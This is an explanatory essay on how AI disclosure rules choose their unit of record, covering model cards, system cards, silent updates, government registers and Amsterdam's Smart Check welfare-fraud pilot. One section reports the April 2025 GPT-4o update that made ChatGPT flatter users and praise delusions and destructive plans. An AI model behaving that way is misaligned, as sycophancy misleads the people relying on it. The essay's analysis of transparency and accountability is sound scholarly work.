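# Choosing the Unit of Disclosure for AI Deployment: Models, Projects, Use Cases, Interactions and Outputs

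## What a unit of disclosure is and how to judge one

AI disclosure rules require companies and public bodies to give outsiders information about the AI they build or use. A record might be a document about a piece of software, an entry in a public list of government projects, a label on a picture or a report of a crash. Whoever drafts such a rule must choose the unit of disclosure, which is the thing each record describes. It might be a model, a project, a use case or a single decision. The choice limits what anyone can later learn from the records, even if people fill them in honestly.

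### One city, seven units

A hypothetical city pays welfare benefits to 100,000 people. It cannot check every claim by hand, so it buys software that scores each claim for fraud risk and flags the riskiest for investigators. Amsterdam and Rotterdam have tried similar systems.

The model is the trained component, here a formula that learned from old investigations how to turn the facts of a claim into a score. The AI system is the working product around the model: the data feed from the benefits office, the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag, the rules that exempt some claims, and the caseworker's screen. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposals for documenting AI and explains that several call for a separate description of the whole system because a component may behave differently once engineers have connected it to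 the others.

A project is one organisation's effort to design, buy, test and run a system, from the first plan to retirement. A use case, which is narrower, is one system that one organisation applies to one task. If the city later ran the same software on housing subsidies, it would have a second use case but the same model. An interaction is one exchange between a person and the system, such as when a caseworker opens a claim and gets back a score. An output is one thing the system produces, here the score or the flag. An incident is an event in which the system causes harm or nearly does. For example, the system flags an honest claimant and the city withholds her rent money for six weeks.

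The vendor that developed the software is the provider, and the city that uses it is the deployer. How the deployer fits a system into its procedures can matter more than anything in the system itself. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, modelled three ways for a municipality to adopt the same AI recruitment tool. In the mildest, the tool screens out applicants who lack a mandatory qualification, and people assess everyone else. In the most far-reaching, applicants below a cut-off in the tool's ranking are excluded before anyone has looked at them. A record that describes only the tool would be identical in both cases.

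### Five records of the same year

In one year the city's system flags 2,000 claims. Investigators find fraud in 700 of them and nothing wrong in the other 1,300. Of the claimants, 10,000 belong to an ethnic minority. Split by group, the year looks like this:

| | Minority | Everyone else | All claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags | 500 (5%) | 1,500 (1.67%) | 2,000 (2%) |
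| Wrongful flags | 400 (4%) | 900 (1%) | 1,300 (1.3%) |

A minority claimant is three times as likely to be flagged and four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Dividing by honest claimants only, the stricter method, barely changes these figures. The record available to an outsider determines how much of this she could discover.

Suppose she has the model card, a short standard document in which a developer describes a model. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, such cards cover intended uses, training data and performance, sometimes by affected group. But the performance figures come from the vendor's tests. Suppose the vendor tested on people exactly like the city's claimants, and that besides the 1,300 wrongful flags the model missed 300 frauds. It was then right about 98,400 people in 100,000, so the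 vendor can truthfully report 98.4% accuracy on the card, though software that never flagged anybody would have scored 99%. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), by the law professors Cofone and Strandburg, gives a starker example of what an average can hide. A system with a 10% error rate overall may be right 97% of the time for one group and 65% for another. The arithmetic works if the second group makes up about 22% of the people.

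A register, or inventory, is a structured public list of the AI systems or use cases that a government or organisation runs. From the city's entry, our outsider would learn that the city scores its welfare claimants, for what purpose and with whose software, which she could not learn from any model card. Whether she also learns about results depends on the schema, the set of required and optional fields in each entry. Many Australian agencies publish a less detailed statement about AI in the agency as a whole. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) defends these statements as a way to show who is in charge, but concedes that they cannot replace assurance about particular systems.

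A notice to the claimant is at the other end of the scale, because it covers only her own case. The city tells each person it investigates in a letter that software helped to select her, which gives her something to contest. Of the 2,000 people who hold such letters, 1,300 know that the flag was wrong, but none can see the other letters.

Ten people who were wrongly flagged complain to an incident database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. If everyone with a wrongful flag is equally likely to complain, about three of the ten will belong to the minority. But if minority claimants complain a quarter as often, because they fear the benefits office or don't speak the language well, only one complaint in ten will come from them. That matches their share of the population, so the reports no longer show the disparity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident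 Database, makes the general point that accumulated reports tend to reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

Only the table of outcomes by group shows the fourfold gap. The table describes a use case over a year, and a clerk makes it by counting outputs. Publishing all 2,000 flags individually would not have shown the gap if the records omitted the claimant's group, or if nobody counted the 98,000 people the system did not flag. The unit therefore determines what a reader could count, but the figures are available only if the schema includes them.

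The table also takes work to produce, because the city has to know which flags were wrong and who belongs to the minority, which it may not record. Cofone and Strandburg suggest workable approximations, such as reviewing a sample of cases more closely or checking later how past decisions turned out. If these fail too, they would look at how outcomes are distributed across groups (here the row of flags) and let a marked disparity shift the burden of justification to the organisation. Such a disparity seems a good reason to ask more questions but too weak as proof, since the gap might reflect a real difference in fraud. Here the last row settles the matter. At everyone else's rates, the minority would have had about 167 flags, 100 of them wrongful. It had 333 more, 300 of them wrongful.

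### Five questions to put to any record

The welfare example suggests a set of tests that apply just as well to a chatbot or a car.

1. Does the record show that the system is in use? A vendor can write the same model card for fifty customers or none. A register entry does better, provided that someone updates it when the city switches the software off.

2. Does it show that the system harmed someone? An empty record proves little. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden and dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. Thirteen hundred needless investigations are about as diffuse as harm gets.

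3. Does it identify the version and the responsible party? If the vendor retrains the model in July, the city's annual table averages two models, and a bad one can hide behind a good one. A persistent identifier, a code that stays with the same system across records, versions and years, would let a reader connect the register entry with the vendor's card and with the complaints. Even "software or human?" can be hard to establish. In the recruitment case that Brännström and colleagues assessed, the provider sent some applicants' answers to outsourced human scorers, and nothing on the recruiter's screen distinguished their scores from the machine's.

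4. Does it allow a reader to compute a rate? For that she needs a denominator, the total number of uses, miles, people or decisions against which to count the harmful events. A rising count of incidents, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, mixes up three things: how readily people report, how widely organisations use the system, and how often it does harm per use. The notes to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the American database of reports about medical devices, warn readers against deriving rates from its reports alone. The numerator can be slippery too. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations in 2025 that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found twelve matching entries, which by their estimate stood for somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

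5. Can the reader act on it? This one has no answer until we know who is reading.

### Auditors, journalists and regulators

An auditor examines a system from the inside, under a contract or legal mandate, and may get the code, data and logs. With the city's raw records, she could build the table of outcomes herself. She usually cannot order the city to change anything, and confidentiality terms may stop her from publishing. Cofone and Strandburg also raise the long-standing concern about who pays her.

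A journalist can draw on published records, freedom-of-information requests and people willing to talk. She can compel very little, but she can publish, and she can compare one city's records with another's. A brief register entry may be more useful to her than a long model card, because it names a department she can send a request to.

A regulator can demand documents and, depending on the law, fine the city or halt the system. But it tends to lack expertise, and it cannot demand documents about a system it doesn't know exists.

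Brännström and colleagues propose that a system is transparent to people in a given role to the degree that they can get answers to their legitimate questions with the access they have. They distinguish knowledge of how the process works, which they compare to a manual in a drawer, from access to what happened in a particular run, which they compare to a wall of live gauges. In one of their examples, an official hearing a rejected applicant's appeal can see the applicant's answers and the score for each, and he notices that some strong answers received low scores. He cannot find out why, because he has no access to the scoring logic and cannot see whether a human or the software did the scoring. An auditor who received only the manual for the welfare system would have much the same problem.

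The claimant is also a reader, and probably the worst served. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Among those who build it, 53% felt that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. Welfare software is a different product, but claimants did not choose it and are unlikely to be better served. In practice, much depends on whether someone with time and skill takes up their case. This fits the conclusion of Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom?* (2018), that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

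### Publication and confidential reporting

A company can disclose information without publishing it. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish both disclosure and publication from documentation, since a company can document a system completely and show the documents to no one outside. Confidential reporting falls between keeping documents internal and publishing them, because the record goes only to a regulator, an auditor or a court. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, have no mandate to share them with the public.

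There are decent reasons for keeping some records confidential. If the city published the exact weight of every factor in its score, a fraudster could adjust a claim to avoid being flagged, and the vendor's competitors could copy its method. A table with very small groups might expose individuals, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests reserving demographic data for auditors and agencies. Cofone and Strandburg accept some of these reasons but think that organisations overstate them, often to avoid scrutiny. They treat public disclosure as the standard. They would start with error rates and outcomes by group, which reveal neither the method nor a way to cheat, and demand more detail in stages if the early figures look bad. This is persuasive for the welfare table, because knowing that 4% of one group was wrongly flagged doesn't help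 anyone evade a flag. If the city instead sent the table to a regulator in confidence, the regulator could act on it, but a journalist couldn't find out what the table contained or whether the regulator had done anything.

### Doubts about disclosure, and noise

Some scholars doubt that disclosure does much good, whatever its unit. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the assumption that seeing a system means understanding and controlling it, and list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They argue that exposure changes little when an organisation can endure the embarrassment, and that code and data show a system at only one moment when it keeps changing. They would rather look across the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software than inside any one part, which is also a reason to distrust the model as the sole unit of disclosure.

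Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, study rules on training data and identify three fallacies.

The specification gap is the difference between a rule's aim and the facts it requires developers to disclose. For example, California requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data include personal information. People who want to know whether the data include their own information would need to query the dataset, which no current policy allows them to do.

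The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring disclosure and checking that it is accurate. Food labels, the favourite model for AI disclosure, are a discouraging precedent. In random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the two American agencies responsible later stopped random sampling.

The impact gap arises when accurate information does not change behaviour. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no alternative to turn to. A welfare claimant, for example, cannot switch to another benefits office.

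This is a reason not to judge a disclosure rule by the number of records it produces, though I don't think it refutes the welfare case for disclosure in general.

Many of those records will be noise, meaning they do not change what a competent reader would conclude or do. If the city's register lists every spelling checker and spam filter beside the fraud score, most of its entries are noise to a regulator looking for discrimination. A single record can also contain noise. Shen and colleagues expect some developers to comply by listing thousands of data sources in no useful order, and Ananny and Crawford describe organisations that deliberately release so much material that nobody finds the part that matters.

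What counts as noise depends on the reader. A fifty-page technical report is noise to most claimants but may be what an auditor needs. The ten complaints are useless to a statistician who wants a rate, but a journalist could follow up by calling all ten people.

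## Model cards and the models people actually use

The welfare vendor's 98.4% appeared on a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after researchers had found errors and biases in commercial software. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Other researchers found biases in software for criminal justice and for detecting toxic comments. These problems came to light only after organisations were using the models, and any documentation developers had written gave buyers little warning.

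Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to publish a one- or two-page card, divided into nine sections, with every model they release. The first section covers who built the model, when, and which version it is, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. The second lists the intended uses and the uses to avoid, an idea partly borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. Other sections cover the groups and conditions that might affect performance, the choice of metrics, the test data, the training data, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

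The most important section of a model card gives the test results, which the developer should split by group and by combinations of groups. A failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why combinations matter. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so separate figures for sex and race would both have looked fine.

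The two sample cards in the proposal describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each does one job, so its developer can guess fairly well how people will use it and test it accordingly. That is much harder with a foundation model, a large general model such as GPT-5 that other companies adapt to many jobs. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* gives the example of speech recognition, which works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors enter the official record and may affect judgments. The developer can measure the error rate but doesn't know how the court uses the transcripts.

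### What developers filled in

The largest study of model cards is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in October 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the 74,970 models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers detected sections by keyword, so their figures measure whether a section existed but not its quality.

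About 74% of the cards described the training, but only 17.4% discussed limitations and 15.4% evaluation. These were among the least completed sections, along with citation details (14.4%) and environmental impact (2.0%). Among the hundred most-downloaded models, 39% of cards discussed limitations and 47% evaluation. When developers reported test results, they tended to give one average over the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to end. About 85% of the few sections on environmental impact came from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically, which suggests that developers will disclose a figure if their tools produce it for them.

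*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a more recent check of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered architecture and evaluation metrics, and about 60% named out-of-scope uses. The sample is too small, and the method too different, to show how much documentation has improved.

### System cards

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, now publish much longer documents. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, while Google, Meta and xAI have kept the name model card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long.

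The content has changed along with the length. Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to know which people a model works poorly for. A system card mostly covers the harm a model could help someone do, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and how well the safeguards prevent it. OpenAI presented the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) as an "end-to-end safety assessment" and rated the model's risks on a four-step scale from low to critical. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

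Meanwhile, some companies have stopped disclosing basic facts about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each fact that a company adequately discloses about its flagship model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

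The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. This drop overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use for training in 2024 but has since stopped. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so other companies' low scores can't be explained by saying that high scores are impossible.

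Companies disclose less about what happens after a model's release than about most other subjects. On average, they earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which includes the main products built on the model, their monthly users and the largest government contracts. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model.

Some companies may not know how their models are used. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said they lack information from customers about how heavily and for what purposes they use the models. Wan and colleagues generally award a point to a company that admits such a gap and names who holds the information. Writer's perfect score for usage data may therefore partly reflect candour about what it doesn't know. That candour deserves credit, but an outsider who wants to know where the model is used still has to ask the deployers.

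### Aliases, snapshots and silent updates

All thirteen companies in the index publish a change log. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what such logs contain and whether a reader can tell which version of a model a published evaluation describes.

Most companies that build on a frontier model never hold a copy of it. Their software sends requests to the provider through an API, and each request names a model. The name may refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that often carries a date, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Or it may be an alias, such as "gpt-5", which the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot at any time. Customers who use an alias get improvements without rewriting their code, but also changes they did not ask for. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models over nineteen months, with ten documented releases. Willison (2025), a software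 developer, called OpenAI's alias for the current ChatGPT model risky to build on because of such changes.

Even a fixed snapshot does not fix everything the user encounters. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish three layers at which a provider can make changes:

- At the model layer, the provider can train the model further or quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power.
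- The system layer surrounds the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider gives the model), safety filters, search tools, the computing time allowed per answer and the routing that decides which model handles a request.
- At the surface layer, the chatbot and the API may differ although both carry the same model name.

A silent update is a change at any layer that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. For example, a provider makes a silent update if it loosens a safety filter without telling anyone, even if the model stays the same.

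To measure disclosure of such changes, Abraham and Bucknall put 29 questions to the public documents and APIs of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The totals matter less than the pattern:

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a date or version | 9 |
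| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A public map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match a served response to its evaluation | 0 |

Eight providers keep a change log, but these logs mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes that are relevant to safety. A company could therefore earn the point that every company received in the Transparency Index while disclosing very little about what changed.

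One person scored the providers, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring them. Abraham and Bucknall also stress that they measured only what an outsider can see, so a provider with a low score may keep excellent internal records.

They looked separately at seven hosts, companies such as Amazon and Together AI that run models, often made by other developers, on their own computers and sell access to them. Hosts can offer the same model for different lengths of time and with different settings. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon kept listing it for another 143 days. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models has content filters, switched on by default, that OpenAI's own API lacks. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses how far it has quantized each model. Six of the seven met three of the four criteria for hosts, which mostly concern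 versions and records.

### The chain of custody

A buyer who reads a safety evaluation wants to know whether it applies to the model that answers her requests. Abraham and Bucknall call the links she would need a chain of custody. The name the API returns must correspond to a particular snapshot, the developer must have evaluated that snapshot, and the content policy must state which snapshot it governs. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine providers.

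GPT-5 is their worked example. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for variants it called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots, but OpenAI did not say in the card which ones it had tested. An auditor who gets a worrying answer from the 7 August snapshot therefore can't tell whether the card's scores apply to it. She also can't tell which usage policy applied during the tests, since OpenAI's policies cover the whole service.

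Anthropic came closest to describing the model that customers use. It uses fixed model identifiers and stated in the Opus 4.7 card that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate a worst case, but those figures do not describe the released model.

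The zero in the last row of the table combines two problems. OpenAI could solve the labelling problem by printing a dated identifier in its card. Proving to an outsider that a remote computer is running that snapshot, with the same system prompt and filters as in the tests, is much harder. The model name in an API response is only the provider's claim. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from the content itself, so any alteration produces a different code. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that providers could bind an evaluation to a fixed version. The hash is a real improvement on a name alone, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version whose code it displays.

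An outsider could instead test the served model and compare her results with the card, but the terms of service may prohibit this. Cohere forbids benchmarking outright, and five other providers restrict competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's best-known faulty update shows these gaps in practice. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year by then, and its system card had raised a closely related danger eight months earlier, in August 2024. The card's section on emotional reliance reported that some early testers used language that might indicate "forming connections with the model", as quoted in Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*.

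OpenAI then made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. According to the *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) for 27 March, one of these reached ChatGPT and the API alias first, and a dated model was planned for the following weeks.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released another update to GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. OpenAI shared no new benchmark results. In its release note, which BGR quoted in full, the company mentioned better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not disclose that the model now flattered people.

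VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon began widely reporting that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, and how alarm grew among AI experts and former executives. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

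OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave the fullest account. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. They also did not yet incorporate research on emotional reliance, the subject of that section in the 2024 card. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

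OpenAI made the repair in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, which softened the flattery but left the faulty model in place. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported Altman's explanation that free users got the previous model back before paying users. Within a week, "GPT-4o" had meant the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and, for some hours, different models for free and paying users. Someone who saved a disturbing conversation that week would need to know the time of day and the type of account to work out which model and instructions had produced it.

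OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It described safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", and it did not count this update as one. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has kept at least part of that promise. In January 2026 its *Model Release Notes* recorded a change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Providers could easily make this kind of system-layer change without announcing it. But the note is two sentences long and, like the one from April 2025, describes only what OpenAI hoped to achieve, with no test results or known limitations.

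### What should require a new document

AI rules often require new documentation after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining those terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A capability trigger requires the provider to repeat the full evaluation if the model's scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, if the model refuses markedly more or fewer requests, or if it gains a dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires updated documentation if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts move too far from its earlier ones. A component trigger requires the provider to publicly log, within a set time, any change to something around the model, such as a filter or the system prompt.

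A capability trigger would probably have missed the April update, since OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. A drift trigger might have caught it if the fixed prompts included requests for opinions on the user's own bad ideas. A component trigger would have covered Sunday's change to the system prompt, but by then users had already noticed the problem.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and expect providers to object to the cost. They also concede that a provider could keep its model's behavior stable on the reference prompts while it changed on others, and that rotating or secret prompts would only partly prevent this. Under component triggers, a provider that adjusts its filters every day would produce hundreds of log entries a year. Most would be noise, but an investigator with a dated complaint could look up the relevant entry.

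California uses a simpler trigger. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

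Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their published safety frameworks. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause a billion dollars of damage, for example through help with a biological weapon. Developers may put all this in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions in general terms.

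Large developers also decide for themselves when a modification is substantial, and their frameworks must describe how they decide. This gives outsiders a published standard to hold them to. But the law does not require a report to identify a snapshot, list deployers or state how many people use the model. A developer that treated an update like OpenAI's as substantial could still publish a compliant report without mentioning flattery, which is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The act's incident-reporting rules and the EU's duties for general-purpose models are separate.

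### How the model does as a unit

The model is still the natural unit of disclosure for dangerous capabilities. Suppose 5,000 companies build products on one model. If the model learned something in training that would help someone make a pathogen, that knowledge is present in all 5,000 products, including a recipe app. The company behind the recipe app has no biologists to test for it and no access to a version of the model without safeguards. The model's developer has both, and can do one good evaluation that serves all 5,000 companies.

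Even an ordinary card takes little time to write for the number of people it reaches. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write cards for 42 popular models, which took forty minutes each on average. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. The argument's one weak point is that capabilities also depend on the system. A deployer who adds search tools or allows more computing time per answer may get abilities out of the model that its developer never measured.

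Model-level disclosure does less well on the five questions. Like the welfare vendor's card, a system card does not show who uses the model, and companies' low impact scores in the Transparency Index suggest that they rarely provide this information elsewhere.

A model card also doesn't show that anyone has been harmed. At best it contains a prediction of harm, sometimes a good one, as with emotional reliance. In April 2025, users discovered ChatGPT's flattery by talking to it, and OpenAI explained it in detail after they complained.

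Model cards only partly identify the version and who is responsible. A card always names the developer, which many complaints about AI do not. It rarely identifies the exact snapshot, and it cannot identify the deployer, who may have added the filter or instruction that caused the problem.

A system card reports many rates, but they are calculated from test prompts. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of a set of hostile questions, nobody can calculate how many unsafe answers it gives per week without knowing how many real questions resemble the test and how many people ask them. Providers publish little about either.

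Whether a reader can act on a model card depends on what she controls. A company choosing between two models can compare their cards, and a regulator in California can hold a developer to what it published. An auditor can check the published results if the developer has named the model snapshot and the terms of service let her run the tests. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to pursue remedies, but a welfare claimant would first have to find out which model had scored her.

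## Welfare-fraud scoring in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Britain: disclosure by project

Governments seldom publish a record of a whole project, which would include the tests that a system failed and any decision to stop using it. Amsterdam came close with Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, by opening its files to journalists. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their findings in June 2025.

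Amsterdam's officials knew from the national childcare benefits scandal how badly such a system could go wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of the MIT Technology Review article, reports that the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned in 2021.

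### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to reduce bias and carry out fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified.

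The model turned fifteen facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, into a risk score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores are fairly easy to trace back to the facts behind them.

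The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often than others, the model could reproduce that bias. Lighthouse Reports also noted that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

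### Four measures of fairness

Before using the model on anyone, the city tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge the results, the city had to decide what counts as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
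|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flags (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

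The false positive share and the false positive rate were almost the same in the invented city, but they differ a great deal here. The figures imply that of every 100 Dutch applicants, 53 had nothing to investigate, and the model flagged 14 of them. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 40 had nothing to investigate, and the model flagged 18 of them. The false positive share, which divides by all applicants, is therefore 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate, which divides only by those with nothing to investigate, is 70% higher.

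Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Suppose a model flags 50% of one group and 35% of another, and wrongly flags 14% of each. The model is fair by Amsterdam's measure, even though 28% of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 40% in the second. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a city generally can't equalise all of these measures at once.

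The first model was biased against migrants and men by the city's chosen measure. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely, and men 14% more likely than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

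### The reweighting and the live pilot

The team tried to repair the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among the cases with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between having a migration background and being worth investigating.

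On the old applications, the repair gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, the city had corrected only for nationality. The model already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports later found that this bias was even greater after the repair.

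In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly went up, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low because the model was trained on data in which problem cases were far more common than in real life. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may partly explain the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% gap would be about 16 people, which is small enough to be due to chance.

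According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, and the conflict is hard to settle because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening in the pilot, leaving the city no caseworkers' results from the same months for comparison. The accounts differ less on bias than they appear to, since a reversal in a sample of this size is compatible with an inconclusive test.

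Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. The project's manager wanted another twelve months of testing. The council backed the alderman in April 2024, and Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

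### What Amsterdam opened

Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents in early 2023, expecting the usual long fight, but Amsterdam handed them over immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city was then confident it had built a fair system.

Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records. So the journalists wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the journalists got back totals by age, sex, nationality and parenthood. Different parts of the story rest on different parts of the file:

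| What the city provided | What the journalists learned |
|---|---|
| Code and technical documents | The model's inputs, the city's aims and its choice of fairness measure |
| Several versions of the model | How the model would score an invented applicant |
| Right and wrong flags by group, first model | The bias against migrants and men |
| The same counts after reweighting | The nationality gap closed, but the gap for parents widened |
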